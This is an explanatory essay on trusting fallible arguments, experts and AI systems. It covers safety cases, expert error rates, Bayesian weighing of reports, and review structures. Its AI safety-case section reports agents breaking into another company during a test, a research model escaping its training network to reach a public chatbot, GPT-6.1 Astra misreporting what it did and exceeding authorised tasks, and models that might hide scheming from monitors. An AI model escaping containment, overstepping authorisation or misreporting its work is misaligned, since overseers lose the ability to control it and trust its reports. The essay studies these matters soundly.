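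"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's rate of heat loss to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which produces additional heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program supplied figures in imperial units to another that expected metric ones. The bank could make all three kinds of mistake, for example by assuming that the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, by leaving fraudsters out of the analysis, or by miscounting the disputes it tested.

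Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe any other outcome. They corrected the flaw and arrived at a lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

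Physicists argued in several stages that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider could not create a dangerous black hole. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth long ago. If that was also wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because the later stages still apply if an earlier one fails.

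As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the gain from a second argument is smaller if both arguments can fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, perhaps because both use the same measurement, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety report settled the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, because 6.5 billion people were at risk. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. The collider has since run without harm, but that outcome was also likely if the risk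 was 1 in 10,000.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, made an even bolder claim, speaking of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No argument written by people could justify using such a figure as the overall risk, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is vastly larger.

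Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that cannot be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but no known mechanism connects the two, so they consider not dropping it just as likely to be disastrous, and the risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to taking AI risks seriously, that a large enough imagined disaster could outweigh any improbability, and argues that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. Those estimates may be wrong, but taking them seriously does not require an argument about one-in-a-billion chances.

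### Hume's regress

If every argument may be flawed, so may the estimate of how likely it is to be flawed. David Hume explored this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that people make mistakes even in arithmetic, so the result of a long sum is only probable. To decide how probable, they must judge their own reliability, but that judgement is also fallible and needs correcting, as does each correction after it. Hume thought every correction would lower the probability further, and that no finite quantity could survive endless reductions. He concluded that logic alone requires "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

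If each check removes a tenth of the remaining confidence, then $0.9^n$ of the original confidence is left after $n$ checks. That is about a third after ten checks and less than a tenth after 22.

Hume expected people to go on believing things despite the argument, because he thought that nature makes them judge as it makes them breathe, and that the later stages of the argument are too strained to influence them. This may explain why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are justified in keeping them.

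A better reply is that doubt about a judgement can raise confidence as well as lower it. Hume's calculation treats any chance of a mistaken judgement as lost confidence, so it has no equivalent of the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose a clerk is 90% sure that a customer deserves a refund, then realises there is a 10% chance that he was too tired to judge properly. If customers deserve a refund in 60% of the cases he judges like this when tired, his confidence should fall to 87%. If the figure is instead 95%, because tiredness makes him too cautious, his confidence should rise to 90.5%.

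Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can raise or lower an estimate of risk. In their examples it raises the estimate only because one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any other estimate would be higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, doubt about a report raises the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate falls to about one in ten million.

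Even if every correction did lower confidence, the total loss could be limited. If the first takes away 10%, the next 1%, the next 0.1% and so on, the share that remains is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.999 \times \cdots \approx 0.89.$$

Hume was therefore wrong that endless reductions must leave nothing. But the reductions have to shrink fast enough. If they are a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, what remains still falls to zero. There is some reason to expect them to shrink quickly, because someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 1% and then doubts that figure may change it to 0.5% or 2%, which barely changes the original conclusion. But a later check could still reveal a mistake that undermines everything before it.

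Checking an argument, unlike merely imagining another way it could be wrong, can justify more confidence in it. Hume noted that a mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more still when his friends approve it. If an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a reviewer who would notice half of all flaws finds none, the chance falls to about 5%. Reviewers who share the author's blind spots reduce it by less, and adding more of them doesn't help find the flaws they all miss.

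### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Around the same time, the British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began working out what these cases might contain.

In the simplest kind of safety case, a developer argues that its model is unable to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with researchers from the institute, sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. Experts list the ways a model could help an attacker, choose tasks that test the abilities required, and show that the model fails those tasks. The argument no longer works once models improve enough to pass. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached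 the "critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new weaknesses in secure systems without human help (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

Researchers at the institute have outlined an argument of the latter kind, based on debate between models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes four main claims: the model has become good at debating, a model that debates well is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim is needed because the other three allow occasional dishonesty, so the case would not cover a task in which a single lie could be disastrous. The case is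 also only a sketch and depends on unfinished research, including work on how to handle arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. Feakins and colleagues criticise this line of work more generally for departing from established safety engineering methods.

Safety cases became a practical matter for OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any such run on a frontier model continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational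 north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the proposal:

- **Alignment training:** developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, check the training data, and track whether models recognise tests.
- **Containment:** models train in isolated environments, which developers repeatedly attack with recent versions of the model to find gaps.
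- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for harmful actions, alerts a person on call, and can pause the run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need further arguments before letting employees or customers use the model.

In an incident eight days earlier, monitoring detected a failure of containment. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. A safety case that relied only on containment would have been wrong. The alert worked, but a case that also relied on monitoring would have needed evidence that people would respond to alerts quickly.

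OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which models act as agents must now have an approved safety case.

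OpenAI also cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the layers, because the layers may not fail independently. The monitor is itself a model, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains, and may share some weaknesses with the model it watches. A model clever enough to escape its environment may also be better at hiding what it is doing.

The claims in a safety case can depend on one another in a similar way. Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the claims Apollo will test, including that models have not attempted this during internal use and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the second claim is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence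 for the first, because some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a wider role for such evidence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each agreed limit on capability. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

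### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published its guidelines, OpenAI also said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task they had authorised without asking. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot.

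Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports one improvement in the new model, which was less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. A test that measured only completed tasks would have favoured the new model. The bank could face the same problem with an assistant that settles more disputes because it no longer stops to ask about doubtful refunds.

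This is a clear case of evidence stopping a release, although none of the reports connect the decision with a formal safety case. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. It was easier than many such decisions because the tests had found definite faults. A safety case is most needed when the tests find no faults and someone has to judge whether they would have found any that existed.

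OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base. If it keeps adjusting them until one passes the same tests, that pass will be weaker evidence than passing the first time, for the same reason as with the age-estimation software in the previous section.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead. They may look for evidence that it is safe, stop when they have enough, and explain away evidence that does not fit. Ord and colleagues warn that this bias can run in both directions, since protesters may be just as eager to find danger.

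The most notorious example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

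Nancy Leveson, who had tested separately written programs with Knight, went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people find what they look for. Supporters of safety cases can accept much of this. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend recording the reasons for doubting each claim and answering them within the case, as the right-hand column of the bank's table begins to do. Ord and colleagues suggest using two teams, one to attempt an objective assessment and the other to try to demonstrate a danger, and having them repeatedly criticize each other's work.

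OpenAI's guidelines ask for written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain why. Several senior managers must review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines also say that those in charge of training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That could make them more careful, but also reluctant to report a flaw in a case they have already approved.

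thezvi would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also doubts that the whole list, even if OpenAI carried it out in full, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about its reliance on listing the remaining risks. A list can include only the risks that somebody has thought of, and a red team made up of the same kind of people may overlook the same ones.

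An organisation can measure how reliably its reviewers find serious mistakes by planting some in old safety cases and counting how many they catch. If they catch seven out of ten, and one in five new cases contains a serious mistake before review, a new case in which they find nothing still has about a 7% chance of containing one. Planted mistakes are probably easier to find than real ones, so the true figure may be higher.

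## Why people rely on human experts, and what carries over to AI

The managers who approve a safety case have seldom checked the proofs or repeated the tests themselves, so they rely on people who have. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that everyone is in this position for most of their beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but he would not live long enough to do it for all of them.

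A patient with enough time may still be unable to do the research behind her diagnosis, judge its quality, or even follow it. Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work.

Hardwig describes the patient as having good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis. He concluded that a rational person must sometimes refuse to think for herself, because a patient who researches her illness and diagnoses herself will usually do worse than one who defers. She can ask other doctors about her own doctor, but then she is relying on them. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that such trust is at least partly blind, even among scientists.

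Hardwig denied that an expert's word is evidence for the claim itself, since the medical case for a diagnosis is no stronger after the patient hears of it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007) challenges his view that the layperson has no evidence. Although the medical case is unchanged, the patient has learned what her doctor concluded. If doctors who give this diagnosis are usually right, she should think the illness more likely, and she can calculate how much more.

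### How much a fallible report should count

Suppose the bank uses a model to identify customers who lie about a disputed charge. The model correctly classifies 95% of liars and 95% of honest customers, and 1% of customers lie. The table shows the results for 10,000 customers.

| | Lying | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 9,900 |
| Customers whom the model reports as lying | 95 | 495 |

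Only 95 of the 590 reports are right, so a customer whom the model reports as lying has a 16% chance of being a liar. This is Bayes' rule, which for a condition $C$ and a report $R$ of that condition gives

$$P(C\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)+P(R\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.16.$$

The report is still informative, because it raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 16%. When the model classifies a customer as honest, that chance falls from 1% to about one in 2,000. If 20% of customers lied, a report of a lie would raise the chance from 20% to 83%.

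The calculation is simpler in odds, as it was for the fallible checker earlier. The report multiplies the odds of a lie by 19 (95% divided by 5%), from 1:99 to 19:99. To weigh any report, a listener needs to know how common the condition is and how much more often the source reports it when it is present than when it is absent. Few people who consult an expert know either number.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

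Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, as a juror often must. He objected to Hardwig's description of trust in experts as "blind", because a juror who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert knows more than the other. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

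A novice can rarely judge an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considers this a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater knowledge. He is warier of quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those without being experts. The fluency of a language model's answer is almost no guide to whether it is correct, since a model can defend a right or a wrong answer in equally polished prose. A model can also produce some reply to nearly any objection, so the reader has to judge whether the reply is good, which a novice cannot do.

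The agreement of other experts can be worth a great deal or nothing. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a listener who has heard him learns nothing by asking them. If two experts, $X$ and $Y$, both assert a hypothesis $H$, their joint word multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\text{ asserts }H\mid H)}{P(X\text{ asserts }H\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\text{ asserts }H\mid X\text{ does, and }H)}{P(Y\text{ asserts }H\mid X\text{ does, and not }H)}.$$

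The second fraction is what $Y$ adds. It equals 1 whenever $Y$ is as likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right, even if $Y$ agrees only 40% of the time.

Suppose an expert $X$ answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A listener who began undecided should be 90% confident after hearing $X$'s answer. If a second expert $Y$ agrees with $X$ 90% of the time when $X$ is right but only 10% of the time when $X$ is wrong, $Y$'s agreement raises her confidence to almost 99%. If $Y$ instead agrees 60% of the time when $X$ is wrong, her confidence rises only to 93%. Models from different companies share many of their errors, so a bank that consults a second model may be closer to the 93% case. Goldman thinks $Y$'s agreement is worth more if $Y$ has done a separate experiment or has looked critically for flaws in $X$'s reasons. Likewise, a second model that fetches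 the merchant's records itself is more useful than one that only reads the first model's answer.

Appraisals by other experts include degrees and licences. Goldman treats these as a kind of agreement too, because established members of a profession certify people who have mastered its methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and outside evaluations, though many published scores come from the company that sells the model.

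Goldman illustrates the effect of such an interest with economic studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bank has the same reason to discount a developer's account of its own model. The model has no financial interest, but its training can still bias its answers. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

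Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. A novice who could already mark an expert's answers would not need the expert, but Goldman points out that many claims become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car's owner can tell that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding engines. Repeated success is very unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine.

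On this point the bank is far better placed than a juror, who cannot look up an expert's past cases during a trial. The bank can test the assistant on thousands of settled disputes before relying on it, which no human expert would agree to. The resulting record is less useful for judging the next model. Goldman argues that a proven expert's students probably share her skill, but a new model may lack some of its predecessor's good qualities, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Some advice also can never be checked. For example, a customer whom the assistant talks out of contesting a charge may never learn whether she would have won.

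### Treating people as thermometers

A person can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works if she knows how accurate it is. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asked whether people should treat other people's beliefs, and their own, in this way. He considered a rule under which someone's confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. Suppose a clerk is right 90% of the time when alert and 60% of the time when tired, and thinks he is equally likely to be either. Under this rule, he should be 75% confident in whatever he decides.

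This becomes uncomfortable when people disagree. If the clerk and the assistant are equally reliable on a kind of dispute but reach opposite answers, the clerk cannot favour his own answer merely because it is his. White suggested that the problem might be less serious than it appears. Machuca (2024) is more pessimistic and argues that people in real disputes know too little about their own or their opponents' reliability for self-trust to settle much. The bank could learn how reliable the clerk and the assistant are by testing both on old disputes.

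Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object to White's rule with a story about two anaesthetists, Anton and Anna, who study the same patient's data. Anton correctly concludes that the right dose is B, and Anna wrongly concludes that it is A. The hospital's cook then mistakenly tells them both that he has fed them mushrooms that make doctors choose the right dose only 60% of the time. According to the rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and they are equally rational. But the data support B, and the rule gives the data no further weight once each doctor has drawn a conclusion.

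Sliwa and Horowitz would instead attach the 60% to the conclusion the evidence actually supports, so Anna too should be 60% confident in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that Anna cannot follow this advice, because if she could tell which dose the data supported, she would not have made the mistake.

The objection has less force for someone who cannot read the data. A porter who hears only the two conclusions has little choice but to treat the doctors as thermometers, and people who ask an AI system about an unfamiliar subject are often in the same position. The bank's clerk, however, can read the data, and if he sees that the assistant has misread the date of a charge, he should not be reassured that it is right 95% of the time.

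The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush's version of White's idea, which corrects a person's confidence for poor calibration. Someone who is right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure should say 70%. The correction requires an independent record of what was true. A doctor who counted a past diagnosis as correct whenever he had felt sure of it would appear to have an excellent record, and so would a model that graded its own answers.

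### What researchers found when they measured experts

Trusted professions have often gone a long time without any such record. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction based on fingerprints in 1911, and courts around the world came to treat fingerprints as nearly conclusive. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people sometimes claimed that experienced examiners had a "zero error rate", although systematic study of the method's accuracy had barely begun when the National Academy of Sciences criticised forensic research in 2009.

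The first large test came a century after the Illinois case. Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a print like those found at crime scenes and a clear print from a known person, and the researchers knew which pairs matched. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time, and five examiners made all six of these errors. When the prints came from the same person, examiners wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once.

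In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, the same group retested 72 examiners about seven months later on pairs they had already seen. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their matches and exclusions, and when they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive". The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a later test of a related skill, in which 226 examiners compared palm prints. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) asked 173 volunteers to judge whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun.

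| Comparison | Wrong matches, when the sources differed | Wrong exclusions, when the source was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Palm prints | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 0.66% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.93% | 1.9% |

These are good results, but they come from volunteers who knew they were taking a test. The chance that a declared match is correct also depends on the other evidence, so a 0.1% error rate doesn't make a match 99.9% certain. Suppose an examiner declares a match for half of all true pairs and for one false pair in 1,000. If other evidence already gives a suspect a one in ten chance of having left the print, a declared match raises that chance to 98%. If the police found him through a database search and his chance was only one in 1,000, a match raises it to 33%. The figure could be lower in real database searches, because they pick out the prints that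 look most alike, which makes false matches more likely.

Reported error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In one study, 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed them to one writer 114 times, a reported error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the total includes 547 inconclusive answers, which in effect count as correct. Without them, the rate is 3.6%. He also objected that the researchers counted a wrong judgement as an error only if the examiner was definite, so a wrong "probably the same writer" did not count.

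The difference here is small, but it could be larger in other cases. Suppose an examiner receives 1,000 non-matching pairs, declares five matches, rules out 495 and calls the other 500 inconclusive. His error rate is 0.5% if the total includes the inconclusive answers and 1% if it excludes them. It is 50.5% if they count as errors, on the view that he should have ruled out every pair. An innocent suspect cares most about false matches, but he may also care about inconclusive answers where the examiner should have cleared him. The bank must likewise decide how to count disputes that the assistant hands over to a clerk. In both cases, it is sensible to publish all the counts.

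Practitioners have been poor guides to their own accuracy. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes how Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates. Some thought a false match was impossible, while others put the false-match rate as high as one in two for comparisons of patterns such as prints. 79% could not give a source for their estimate.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that fingerprint examiners follow no standard method, so even when measured error rates are low, nobody can say which procedure produced them or whether an examiner elsewhere uses it. They contrast this with eyewitness research. About a third of real witnesses pick out someone the police know to be innocent, even under recommended procedures, but decades of experiments have shown which ways of running an identity parade reduce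 mistakes. An AI system combines features of both. A developer can freeze a model and its instructions and run exactly the same system anywhere, which no laboratory can do with its examiners, but nobody can fully describe the method the model uses.

Political experts did much worse than fingerprint examiners. From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave probabilities for events such as a change of government or a rise in military spending. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on questions with three possible outcomes, the experts as a group did worse than someone would have by giving each outcome a one in three chance. They also did much worse than simple statistical rules, though better than a group of students. The experts whom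 the news media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than the rest.

Keeping score made it possible to find better forecasters. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011, Tetlock's team identified the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year. About 70% of them were in the top 2% again a year later, too many to be explained by luck. Most had no professional standing in politics.

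The public trusted both fingerprint examiners and political commentators before anyone had measured their reliability, and only the examiners turned out to deserve much of that trust. Even long-standing trust is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Developers at least publish test results when they release an AI system, though the earlier sections give reasons for reading those results carefully.

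### Whether a reliable process is enough

Some philosophers think measured reliability is all a user needs. Goldman developed the theory behind this view, process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in trusting their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. A simulation of the climate may involve so many calculations that no person could follow them, a condition that philosophers call epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are nevertheless right to trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process. They call this position computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence for such reliability:

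- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and scientists check that the results agree with the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** the results survive reasonable changes in the assumptions.
- **History:** similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who understand the subject build the simulation and interpret what it produces.

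The bank could look for all four in its assistant, but it would find less evidence. A climate model contains equations that physicists tested long before anyone wrote the program, while a language model's abilities come from training. No established theory predicts which requests the language model will get wrong. Verification needs a specification, and many requests don't have one. The history may also belong to an earlier model. These gaps don't refute computational reliabilism, but they mean that a user of a language model has to rely more heavily on tests of the finished system.

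Critics reply that a good record can conceal a dangerous mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had put those patients straight into intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home. A neural network was the most accurate program, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same rule, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

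A reliabilist can answer that the network was accurate only for patients who received the usual care, so its record did not apply to the proposed use. That is correct, but the researchers discovered the problem through the readable rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should use models people can read for important decisions, and that such models are often just as accurate. Her argument is strongest for tables of medical or financial records. Nobody has a readable model that can answer a customer's letter as well as a language model can.

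London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends opaque systems by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Trials showed that the drugs helped, and he thinks careful testing matters more than explanation. The comparison is fair where a trial resembles the later use, as it usually does for a drug. The comparison fits a general assistant less well, because people keep finding new uses for the assistant.

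People may want reasons for a decision even when the decision-maker is highly accurate. American law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the specific reasons, which allows the applicant to correct a mistake or challenge the decision. A customer who is refused a refund by a bank's AI assistant could want reasons for the same purposes, even if the assistant were right 99.9% of the time.

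Another group of philosophers accepts that people may rely on machines but denies that people can trust them. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished the two by how a person feels when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk, and if he had slept in, they would have felt disappointed but not betrayed. People who trust someone count on that person's goodwill as well as on regular behaviour. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems have no attitudes such as goodwill and nobody can hold them responsible.

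This dispute is partly about the meaning of "trust", and a bank that has measured its assistant's failure rate can decide what to do without settling it. But a customer who "trusts the assistant" may think someone has promised to look after her interests, and only the bank can make that promise.

### Where an AI system differs from an expert

People are familiar with the mistakes other people make. They listen for hesitation and are careful with a doctor at the end of a night shift. A weak lawyer may overlook a precedent but rarely invents one. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including names and quotations, and courts have continued to find invented cases in other briefs. The two lawyers had checked their brief much as they might have checked a colleague's draft. A reader who looks for errors where a person would make them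 may miss a model's errors.

People also treat skill at one task as a sign of skill at others. A driving test lasts less than an hour, but passing it entitles a person to drive for decades. This works because someone who can manage a roundabout can almost certainly also recognise a child in the road, even though the test does not check this. The inference can fail even for people, as it did for Tetlock's experts, whose extensive knowledge of a country did not make them good at forecasting its politics. It is weaker still for language models. In the Checkers Jumping puzzle described earlier, o4-mini made most of its mistakes in writing down the position after a move, which most people would find easier than choosing the move. Passing a medical examination shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that it has the untested abilities of the people who usually pass.

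Experts also have money and careers at stake. The judge in the New York case fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and a doctor who harms patients through carelessness may lose her licence. This gives experts a motive to take care and to admit when a question is beyond them. But having a stake can also distort their judgement. Goldman observes that an expert witness who works regularly for one side has a financial reason to give that side strong testimony. An AI system has no career to protect. Its developer has a reputation, but a single wrong refund hardly affects it, so the motive to prevent that error has to come from the bank or the clerk.

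The largest difference may be in how errors spread. If 500 clerks at different banks each settle 20 disputes under a new rule, and each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading it, then on average five clerks will misread it and settle 100 of the 10,000 disputes wrongly. If one model with the same 1% chance settles all 10,000, the average is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that misreading the rule causes no errors and a 1% chance that it makes every decision wrong.

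A mistake is easier to notice when only a few clerks make it, because their decisions differ from everyone else's. Monson and colleagues found that a limited number of firearms examiners made most of the errors, so a laboratory that tests its staff can retrain those few. When millions of people consult the same model, they may all receive the same wrong answer, and comparing answers will only make them more confident in it. But once somebody discovers the mistake, the developer can correct it in every copy at once, whereas a mistaken belief among doctors may have to be corrected one doctor at a time.

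## How institutions keep the errors of fallible people in bounds

A bank with 500 clerks expects some of them to misread a rule. It has colleagues check their decisions, collects reports of what went wrong, and pays outside auditors to look for errors its staff missed. These people make mistakes too, so how many errors go uncaught depends heavily on how the bank organizes their work.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out what difference the arrangement makes. In their model, an organisation has to accept or reject projects, and its reviewers sometimes reject a good one or accept a bad one. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, someone whose project is rejected can take it to another reviewer, and one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability $p$, two reviewers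 accept it with probability

$$p^2 \text{ in a hierarchy}, \qquad 1-(1-p)^2 \text{ in a polyarchy}.$$

Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 96% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 89.6% | 10.4% |

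With two reviewers, the organisation can only trade one kind of error for the other. Compared with a single reviewer, the hierarchy rejects 16 more of every 100 bad projects and 16 more of every 100 good ones, while the polyarchy accepts 16 more of each.

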